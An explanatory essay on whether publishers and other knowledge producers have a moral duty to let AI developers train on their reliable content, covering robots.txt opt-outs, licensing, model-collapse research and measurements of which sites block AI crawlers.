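# Do knowledge producers owe anything to the quality of AI training data?

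## How published knowledge reaches AI models, and what owing could mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text, mostly from the public web. Much of the reliable text comes from knowledge producers, meaning people and organizations, such as scientists, publishers, encyclopedias and government agencies, whose work is to create, check or publish reliable information. Many of them now block AI companies from using their work or charge them for it. Whether they are morally free to do so, or owe something to the quality of what models learn, is an ethical question, separate from the copyright question before the courts. A publisher may have a legal right to refuse access and still be wrong to refuse it.

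One example is a publisher of medical reference pages, which doctors write and other doctors check. The pages list the usual dose of a drug, the medicines that react badly with it, and the signs that a headache needs an ambulance. Subscriptions and advertising pay for the checking. The site now gets heavy traffic from crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, and some of these belong to AI companies. If the publisher blocks them, people who ask a chatbot about the drug may get an answer based on worse sources. But if it lets them in, some of those people will never visit the site.

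### From web page to model

A crawler downloads a page, stores a copy, and follows its links to other pages, where it does the same. Some developers (the companies and institutions that train AI models and decide what to train them on) run their own crawlers. Others start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited three widely used text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all of which derive from that archive. The medical page can therefore reach a developer whose own crawler never visited the site, and a publisher that blocks every AI company's crawler but allows Common Crawl's can still have its pages used for training.

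The makers of these collections then apply automatic filters, which Longpre and colleagues describe as removing duplicate pages, low-quality content and personal details such as addresses. After filtering, C4 still draws on nearly 16 million web domains and Dolma on about 45 million. Filters on this scale mostly check the form of a text. They easily remove a garbled page full of advertising, but a fluent page with the wrong dose may well survive, because detecting the error would require comparing the page with the medical literature. To that extent, developers depend on someone having got the dose right before the page was collected.

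During training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, likewise defines AI training as using material to modify the learned parameters of a generative model. The medical page, along with thousands of others about the same drug, has slightly changed these parameters. The model may reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data, but it does not hold the page as a document that anyone could open and correct.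 If the recommended dose changes next year, the model will continue to reflect the old one until the developer trains it again.

Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. Developers produce some of it deliberately, for instance by having a model turn a textbook chapter into questions and answers. Crawlers also collect it by accident, because models generate a growing share of web pages. The quality of synthetic data bears on the moral question. If developers can make an adequate substitute for checked medical text, a publisher's refusal to supply that text does users little harm, although developers would still need the publisher's pages if they made the substitute by rewriting them. Refusal does more harm if training on model output makes later models worse, an effect known as model collapse.

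### Retrieval

A chatbot can also use the medical page without being trained on it. In retrieval, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, with no change to its parameters. If the publisher corrects a dose in the morning, an answer that afternoon can include the correction and link to the site.

The large developers give site owners some control over whether their content is used for training, retrieval or both. OpenAI runs one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for ChatGPT's search features, OAI-SearchBot, and a site can allow either without the other. ChatGPT-User opens pages when a user's request calls for it, and OpenAI warns that a site's crawler rules may not apply to those visits. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar set of three, but states that a site can keep its content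 out of answers to such requests by disabling the user-triggered fetcher. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single Google control that covers both training Gemini models and retrieval in the Gemini apps, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode in Google Search. A medical publisher that wants to supply current answers but refuse training can set that preference with OpenAI, whereas Google's control only lets it allow both or refuse both.

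Suppose a publisher has a duty to people who ask chatbots medical questions. Letting chatbots retrieve its work, but not letting developers train models on it, might be enough to fulfil that duty, unless the chatbots answer many of those questions from their parameters alone.

### What a producer can do

The publisher has four main responses, and it can mix them.

It can leave its pages open to every crawler. This takes no effort, although it is not free: someone pays for the servers.

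A knowledge producer can sell AI developers a licence to its content. In October 2025 Harvard University announced that Microsoft would pay a fee for Harvard Medical School's consumer health content on specific diseases and wellness topics, according to Reuters' *Harvard Medical School licenses consumer health content to Microsoft* (2025). The school's publishing division regularly sells such licences, and Harvard Health Publishing's *Harvard Health Content Licensing* lists AI applications among its customers, along with insurers and drug companies. A licence gives the developer reliable text and the publisher money for more checking. It may also leave developers who cannot pay with poorer material.

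A publisher can opt out by declaring that its content may not be used for AI. The declaration usually goes in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later made it a formal specification. Each group of rules in the file names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not visit. A crawler is meant to follow the group with its own name, or the general group if there is none, and may visit everything if no rule applies. Compliance is voluntary, because the file cannot block a crawler. *RFC 9309* states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules are not a form of access authorization. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) reviews measurements from earlier years, which suggest that the major AI crawlers generally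 comply.

Two features of robots.txt matter for the ethics. First, a site's silence counts as permission to crawl, but it is doubtful that it also expresses consent to training. Longpre and colleagues expressly decline to read silence as consent, and in Keller and Thomson's draft a site without a stated preference has the value "unknown". Second, robots.txt was made to regulate crawlers' visits, whereas the current dispute is about how the content is used. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that Google repeated this point in an October 2026 video, saying that the standard covers crawling but does not settle what happens to the content afterwards.

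Days later, on 30 October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared training opt-out within that same file. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that a site owner write a purpose, such as AI training, in the line where a crawler's name normally goes, so that one rule addresses every participating company. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official status at the IETF and no equivalent setting for search, but that adoption by four large companies could make it the standard in practice. Anthropic began to recognise the signal on the day of the announcement. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it in the coming months. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back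 one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply the signal to retrieval in Gemini. An opt-out may not cover pages already collected, since Anthropic describes a block on its training crawler as a request to exclude a site's future materials.

Finally, the publisher can set its server to refuse requests from crawlers. In *AI Bot traffic*, Mulvany (2025) describes the experience of BMJ, the publisher of the British Medical Journal. Bots had come to outnumber human visitors on its journal websites, with more than 100 million requests in three weeks from data centres in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the load was slowing the sites for legitimate readers. When the hosting provider switched on bot protection, it blocked almost anything that resembled communication between machines, including the systems that verified subscribing institutions' right to read. BMJ had to choose between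 turning the protection off and listing the permitted addresses by hand. Blocking can therefore shut out legitimate readers, and publishers sometimes do it for reasons unrelated to AI training, such as keeping their sites usable.

Publishers often combine these responses. *robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis of large publishers by the consultancy FT Strategies, includes the Associated Press, which blocks OpenAI's training crawler in its robots.txt file despite an announced collaboration with the company. A producer can publicly block a crawler and still supply material privately, so a robots.txt file is weak evidence that the producer's material is missing from a model.

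### Kinds of duty

Philosophers distinguish several things that "owe" can mean, and the medical publisher's case looks different under each.

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as the publisher's duty not to post false doses in order to spoil the models that learn from them. A positive duty is a duty to do something, in this case to supply or improve content. Many moral theories treat negative duties as stricter, partly because anyone can fulfil them at any time by not acting, while positive duties take money and effort that other good causes also need.

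It is unclear whether a publisher that blocks a crawler is withholding help or causing harm. If it is only withholding help, it could breach only a positive duty. But its pages may have been open for twenty years, and people may have come to rely on systems that draw on them. Blocking the crawler then looks more like removing a support. Still, most people accept that someone who stops giving help that was hers to give has allowed a harm rather than caused it. Much depends on whether the open pages were a continuing gift or had become something on which others had a claim.

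Perfect and imperfect duties, a distinction familiar from Kant, differ in how much latitude they leave. A perfect duty requires a definite act. If the publisher has signed a licence, for example, it must deliver the content on the agreed date. That duty is also positive, so the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties is not the same as the one between negative and positive duties. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help people in need, requires its holder to adopt an end but leaves open when, how and how much to do for it. Suppose the publisher has an imperfect duty to help the public get sound medical information. It could keep its pages free for human readers, give its archive to a public health service or admit crawlers, and no single developer could complain if it chose one of the first two. An argument that starts from the good that information does and concludes that the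 publisher must open robots.txt to GPTBot has to explain why the publisher may not choose another way to help.

Some duties come with a role. A lifeguard must swim out to a drowning stranger when other bathers might be excused, because she has taken the job and people rely on her to do it. Similarly, a scientist, a commercial publisher and a health ministry may owe different things even if their pages are equally good. What each role includes still has to be settled, and most of these roles took shape before language models existed.

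Some acts are also good without being required, and philosophers call these supererogatory. Perhaps a publisher that donates its whole archive, cleaned and formatted for training, is doing something of this kind. If access is a gift, the publisher deserves thanks for granting it and can't fairly be blamed for opting out.

Stronger reasons can outweigh even a real duty. The publisher may owe something to people who use chatbots and still be right to block AI crawlers, if their traffic is bringing down the site for patients or if lost income would end the medical checking that makes the pages valuable.

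### Who could have a claim

If the publisher owes access, there should be someone to whom it owes it. The model itself is the least promising candidate. One can owe something only to a being one can wrong, and whether any AI model is such a being is disputed. Even if one were, we would still need an argument that accurate dosage tables serve its interests rather than those of the people who ask it questions.

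Knowledge producers can owe a developer something. Harvard accepted Microsoft's fee, so it owes Microsoft what the contract promises. Without a contract or some earlier favour, it is hard to see why a publisher should have to improve a company's product, any more than a farmer has to give a bakery free flour. The developer can make an offer and go elsewhere if the price is too high.

By contrast, a user who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together has his health at stake, and he may have no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The public is a wider group. It includes the child whose parent followed a chatbot's advice, and people who never use a chatbot but live among neighbours and officials who form their beliefs with one. Reliable training data benefits all these people and unreliable data can hurt them, so in nearly every serious version of the claim, producers owe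 this duty to users or the public.

A publisher can usually reach a chatbot's users only through the chatbot's developer, which decides how to filter the text, what to charge and whether to show the source. A duty to users would therefore require the publisher to give something valuable to a company that sells it on. Defenders of such a duty can reply that a patient needs the information just as much when a company profits from providing it. Opponents can answer that the patient is free to read the original page.

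### Four theses

The possible answers to the whole question run from a demanding duty to none at all. Four of them mark out the range.

- Producers owe access. They must let models learn from their reliable content, with no return required, because users or the public need it.
- Producers owe access on fair terms. They may insist on such things as payment, credit or a tolerable crawling rate, and may refuse a developer that rejects reasonable conditions, but they may not refuse whatever the offer.
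- Producers owe only not to do damage. They may close their sites to every crawler for any reason or none, so long as they do not corrupt what others learn from.
- Producers owe nothing, and developers owe everything. Whoever builds and sells a model must answer for the quality of its data, including the work of finding good sources and catching bad ones.

For the medical publisher, an unpaid opt-out is wrong on the first thesis and permissible on the last two. On the fair-terms thesis, it depends on what the developer offered. The two theses that require access also depend on facts, above all on whether the publisher's pages noticeably change the answers people get. A duty not to do damage depends only on whether false medical text can mislead someone.

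The thesis that places all responsibility on developers is the most ambiguous of the four. On its weaker reading, producers have no special duties towards AI, only the ordinary duties of any author, so the thesis is close to the one about damage. On the stronger reading, a publisher that planted a false drug dose to spoil a model would not have wronged the patient who later took it, because catching the error was the developer's job. A defender of that reading has to explain why the developer's duty to check would cancel the publisher's duty not to deceive.

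## Whether models need a continuing supply of human text

One argument for a duty to supply reliable text starts from the prediction that models will get worse. Models write a growing share of the web, and models that learn from such output get worse with each generation. Only new and reliable text from people can stop the decline, so the people who produce it should keep it available. On this argument, a medical publisher that blocks crawlers withholds its own pages and also contributes to the decline of systems that many other people rely on.

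Researchers have shown this decline, called model collapse, many times in equations and in small models. Whether it threatens large commercial models is much less clear and depends mostly on what developers do with their older data.

### How models lose rare facts

The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It defines model collapse as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often much less variety.

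Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error, which compound over the generations. The main one comes from sampling. A model passes on only what it generates, and any limited amount of text leaves things out. Suppose a model mentions a rare drug interaction in three of every million sentences on average, and the next model is trained on a million of its sentences. There is about a 5% chance that none of them mentions the interaction. Then the next model learns nothing about it, and neither does any later model trained only on its output.

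A model may also be too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks will have its top between them, perhaps where there are no data, and collecting more data will not fix this. Finally, the training procedure that adjusts the parameters has its own biases, so it can miss the best settings even when the model is large enough and the data are plentiful.

Models trained on the output of earlier models tend to lose rare facts first. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed for a simple model of word frequencies that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred a thousand times would last about a hundred times as long as one that occurred ten times. Collapse of this kind could ruin a chatbot's answers about a disease with a few hundred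 patients, for which there may be only a handful of good pages, while hardly changing its answers about aspirin.

Shumailov and colleagues tested for this behaviour in language models by further training OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, though they still learned part of the task. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

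The model was tiny by current standards. The team also generated text from it by searching for the most probable continuations, a method that itself removes variety.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with only two parameters. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people and fits a bell curve to them, recording its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). She generates n artificial heights from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial heights, and repeats the process.

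If she fits each curve by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, the variance shrinks. She does not know the true mean, so she has to measure distances from the mean of her sample, and a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average, this makes her estimate too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After k generations the expected variance is

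original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^k

With 100 heights, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. Very tall and very short people disappear from the data first.

She can remove the bias by calculating the variance with n − 1 instead of n as the divisor. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still eventually falls to zero. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor. These factors average one, but their product tends to shrink, because a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original. The mean also drifts away from the true value, since nothing corrects it.

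Suresh and colleagues estimate that the spread takes roughly n generations to vanish, where n is the sample size. With a million heights instead of 100, the expected variance after 100 generations would still be 99.99% of the original. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) showed that if the sample grows fast enough, for example by doubling each generation, the error in the mean stays bounded even if no real data are added after the start.

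Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, so by this reasoning the overall variety of their output would shrink very slowly. But that volume does little to preserve a fact that appears in only five documents, because the relevant sample for that fact is those five documents.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

In these examples, each generation of models learns only or mainly from the previous one's output. Developers have no reason to work that way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with one in which each generation learns from the original data and everything that models have generated since.

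Gerstgrasser et al. (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, each generation of models predicted the test stories less well. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this difference, because models still got worse when the old stories were replaced with a synthetic collection that grew at the same rate.

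The team found much the same with a model that generates the shapes of molecules. But with a model that generates faces, the error kept rising with accumulated data, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also calculated the error for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of data points that each generation adds, and σ² the variance of the random noise in the data. The first model, which learns from real data alone, has an expected error of

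E = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

If each generation's data replace the last, the error after k generations is E × k. If the data accumulate, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its initial value. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its initial value under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because it dilutes each new batch of data. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the total when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted parameters a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

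In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthened the mathematics for both bell curves and regression, proving that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

The result for accumulated data counts heavily against the argument for a duty. The error stays bounded even though no new human data enter after the start and the original data become a smaller and smaller share of the whole. An archive is therefore enough to limit the error, without the continuing supply on which the argument depends. In the language experiments, even the "real" data were stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people.

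### What counts as collapse

An error can stay bounded and still be larger than it needed to be. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of that set is synthetic. In their regression model it eventually stops. The error that remains is roughly

p² × D

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real data. Adding more data of the same mixture does not remove it. They conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause strong model collapse, and they report supporting tests on image networks and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

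"Collapse" is a strong word for this. If p is 1%, p² is 0.01%, so unless the synthetic data are very inaccurate, the model stops improving very near the point it would have reached without them. If p is 25%, p² is about 6%, which matters more.

Dohmatob and colleagues also count data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the real data. By that definition, a forum where people confidently repeat wrong doses is synthetic, while an accurate machine translation of a medical page is barely synthetic. Their theorem is a reason to care about the accuracy of training data, whether a person or a model wrote it.

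Much of the disagreement about collapse comes from researchers defining it differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses if its average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under another four, it collapses if its output loses all variety, if whole categories vanish or blur together, if rare cases vanish, or if the output includes things that never occurred in the real data. Under the last, which fits Dohmatob and colleagues' result, it collapses if extra data improve it less than they should.

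The same evidence can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. One team found that an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the early experiments for assuming that developers discard their data after training each model. Web text remains available after a training run, and the leading developers have already collected large amounts of text from before AI output became common. Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety. By this estimate, developers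 using text on the scale of the web could train trillions of models before anyone noticed the onset of collapse.

They forecast that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They do expect models to lose rare data, though they cannot say how much or how quickly, and they warn that minorities will often bear the harm. The forecast rests partly on judgment, since they weigh studies by how realistic the assumptions seem, and Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study. But the criticism of the early experiments is sound. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible. That is true of a line of models whose original data are gone, but a developer who has an archive of the data can train a new model from it.

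### Synthetic data that someone has checked

Developers usually filter generated text before training a model on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this filtering. In the study, a verifier, which may be a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each generated example, and the model learns from the accepted ones.

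For linear regression, filtering can provably improve the model at first, because it reduces random error. After many rounds, however, the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. It approaches the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but otherwise it acquires the verifier's bias, and the early gains may level off or reverse.

Their most striking test used a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. After 40 more rounds of training on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. The verifier used for filtering had supplied information that the 500 images lacked. The results also matched the theory in a test that trained a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news articles.

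Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that a model's average score can hide declines in particular topics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on synthetic school mathematics problems. The model improved in some topics it already handled well, such as money, and got worse in some of its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

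One training method generates problems aimed at a model's weaknesses and has a stronger model check the answers. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests after this training, compared with 71.1% before it and 71.9% after training on human data. The gain is small, but the checked synthetic data did slightly better than the human data.

A checker can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but somebody has to observe, in a trial or in patients, whether a new drug reacts badly with an old one, and the checker needs access to the result. Verification therefore reduces how much human text a developer needs, but not the need for accurate sources to check against. The medical publisher's pages might be more useful for checking generated text than as a few thousand training pages among billions.

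### Models that learn from one another

Most of this research studies a single line of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. But real models learn from a web that includes text from many companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow runs from one model to another if the second learns from the first one's output. Natural data count as a stable source, as does a model that its developer never retrains.

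Suppose three companies train their models only on each other's output, round after round. Wu and colleagues prove that all three models eventually collapse, meaning that their error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. If a fourth company takes 90% of its data from people and 10% from one of the three, its model collapses too, because the closed group's errors keep entering its training data. But a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if all of those data trace back to stable sources.

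The proof covers regression and related statistical methods over an endless series of rounds, and the tests on real data used small images. The proof also assumes that every source feeding a model supplies at least a fixed share of its data in each round, so the result would not apply to a developer that detected and removed the bad output. Still, even a developer that has kept its old data can be harmed by continuing to train on the output of models that lack such data, so it has a reason to want machine-written pages marked.

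Variety among models may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, then pooled their output and redistributed it for ten rounds. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but the group of four did best over all ten. Splitting the data made each model worse at first but slowed the later decline. The benefit remained when the researchers mixed in 10% of the original text at each round.

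### How much of the web comes from models

These results matter more if models already write much of what crawlers collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran detection software on the pages and corrected for its mistakes, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare.

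The increase is uneven. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how central they are in the web's network of links. The top tier has a few hundred sites, including Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and Harvard, while the lowest is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier of sites | 11.6% |
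| Least central tier of sites | 27.5% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

The figures don't measure accuracy. They count a page that a doctor wrote and a chatbot tidied for grammar the same as one that a chatbot invented entirely. A quarter of pages is also not the same as a quarter of training data, because developers filter what they collect and give some sources more weight than others.

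The trend is also open to dispute. Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the firm Graphite that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable between early 2025 and early 2026. Both findings can be right, since the AI share of the whole web would still rise if new pages had a stable share that was higher than that of existing pages.

By this estimate, about three quarters of web pages contain no AI text, and older snapshots of the web still exist. These conditions are very different from the experiments in which synthetic data replaced everything else. But the synthetic share is large enough that a developer who trained on an unfiltered crawl would meet the condition under which Dohmatob and colleagues expect extra data to stop helping.

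The pages least affected by model-generated text are on government, university and other central sites, many of them run by the knowledge producers whose duties are in question. If those sites block crawlers, a larger share of the text that remains open will come from models.

### What an archive cannot supply

The research on accumulated data treats the truth as fixed. In the regression model the real relationship never changes, and in the language experiments models are always tested on the same collection of text. If the truth is fixed, a good archive may be enough, and preventing collapse depends mainly on how developers store, filter and check their data. The medical publisher could then block every crawler without causing models to decay.

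But medicine changes, and an archive that ends in 2022 contains nothing about the trial results of a drug first tested in 2025, or about a side effect that doctors noticed last month. Having a model rewrite the archive adds neither fact. A verifier that lacks the new information cannot help, and might reject a correct statement because it conflicts with the old guidance.

To prevent collapse, Shumailov and colleagues asked that developers keep access to the original data and that new data from sources other than language models remain available. The work on accumulation suggests that keeping the original data may be enough to prevent collapse, but models still need the new data to stay up to date.

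This gives the argument for a duty a better but narrower premise. People ask chatbots about the present state of medicine, law and public affairs, and without new information the answers will be out of date. Models therefore need new knowledge of the world, but humans need not write the text that conveys it. A hospital that records side effects supplies new knowledge even if a model drafts the report. Human writing doesn't always do so, since a paraphrase of an old textbook adds no new information.

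Producers owe less under the narrower premise. It gives the medical publisher no reason to open pages from the 1990s that developers already have. Often it supports only letting models retrieve text, not training them on it.

Other sources can also substitute for a publisher's text. When a drug agency changes a recommended dose, the news reaches models through the agency's notice, press reports and many other pages, so one publisher's refusal will probably make little difference to the models' answers.

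Withholding one source may make a large difference when almost nobody else has the information. Suppose a specialist clinic maintains the only current guide to treating a very rare disease. The archive holds last year's treatment, no other site has the new one, and the few old mentions of the disease are the kind of material models lose first. If the clinic closes its guide to both crawlers and retrieval, a patient who asks a chatbot may well be told about the old treatment.

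## What is lost when reliable sites block AI crawlers

A clinic that blocks AI crawlers from the only current guide to a rare disease is an extreme case. The more common argument is that reliable producers as a group are shutting crawlers out while sites that publish falsehoods stay open, so models learn from worse sources every year.

The argument depends on four claims: reliable sites block more often than unreliable ones, the blocks keep those sites' information out of models, developers fail to make up the loss, and users get worse answers as a result. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the other three is much weaker.

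### Which sites block

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues made the most direct comparison of reputable and misinformation sites. They took 3,369 reputable sites, with high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and 710 misinformation sites, with low ones, from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for political bias and accuracy. They then fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven places around the world and looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one of these crawlers from the entire site, compared with 9.1% (45) of the misinformation sites.

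Archived copies of the files show that in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Some sites were probably reacting to how developers behaved. In June 2024, news reports said that Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 sites, almost all of them reputable, withdrew the partial access they had given its crawler.

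Reliability may not fully explain the gap. Larger organizations have more staff to maintain these files and often more valuable content to protect. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could reach 14 misinformation sites among the web's 10,000 most popular, and four barred at least one AI crawler. That is a higher share than among misinformation sites in general, though the sample is tiny. The reliability ratings are human judgments and mostly cover English-language outlets.

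*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a similar pattern among 3,668 news outlets, using the same organization's ratings. GPTBot was disallowed by 55.4% of the outlets with high factual reporting, 8.4% of those with a mixed record and 3.7% of those with a low one.

The number of sites is a poor guide to the amount of text, so in their earlier audit of 14,000 web domains, Longpre and colleagues estimated the share of text in tokens. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. For the 2,000 largest domains in each collection, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for the news sites among them it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted much more of C4 overall, about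 45% of its text, but most crawlers do not act on them.

Later counts vary widely because they cover different kinds of sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, tracks about 500 publishers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) samples young software and finance companies, which mostly want people to find their websites. The table gives the share of sites that block GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler.

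| Sites | Date | Block GPTBot | Block OAI-SearchBot | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | 56% | 23% | FT Strategies |
| About 500 publishers | 2026 | 38.1% | 20.0% | IPTC |
| 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 16.8% | 6.7% | AnswerIndex |
| One million most popular sites | September 2025 | 10.6% | not given | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 startups | October 2026 | 1.9% | 0.5% at most | Mehri and colleagues |

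The figures also depend on how researchers count blocking. AnswerIndex first reported a blocking rate of 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted every site that denied access to its robots.txt file as blocking. It later left those sites out, since the standard allows crawlers to treat a site as having no rules if they cannot get the file.

Blocking is most common among the biggest news sites. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler, and 71% block at least one retrieval crawler. A search specialist at the Telegraph said publishers do this because they get almost nothing in exchange. Some publishers now bar all bots by default. Dow Jones, which owns the Wall Street Journal, does so with more than 60 exceptions, including three bots run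 by OpenAI, which has a licence. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers have such a default so far, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

The trend could also reverse, because publishers that block crawlers may lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares large publishers that blocked AI crawlers at different times before May 2024 with those that had not yet done so or never did. It estimates that blocking reduced visits by about 7% within six weeks, perhaps because chatbots then mentioned the publisher less often. The estimate for human visitors alone is similar but less precise. Some publishers unblocked the crawlers in 2024.

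### What a block keeps out

Since compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, a rule against a crawler may not stop it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the rules on websites they controlled and watched how bots responded. Compliance differed between kinds of bot and tended to fall as the rules became stricter. The large developers' training crawlers have a fairly good record, but bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question seem to do worse. According to Digiday, TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in late 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. For page-fetching agents in Europe in the first half of 2026, TollBit's figure was about 15%, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). TollBit profits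 from publishers' concern about bots, but newsrooms have reported the same problem too, including a Californian one in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026).

Misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested each site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Servers refused ClaudeBot at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. They refused Anthropic-AI, an older name, at 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites. The large gap between the two groups' robots.txt rules therefore shrinks for Anthropic-AI and disappears for ClaudeBot when measured by server refusals.

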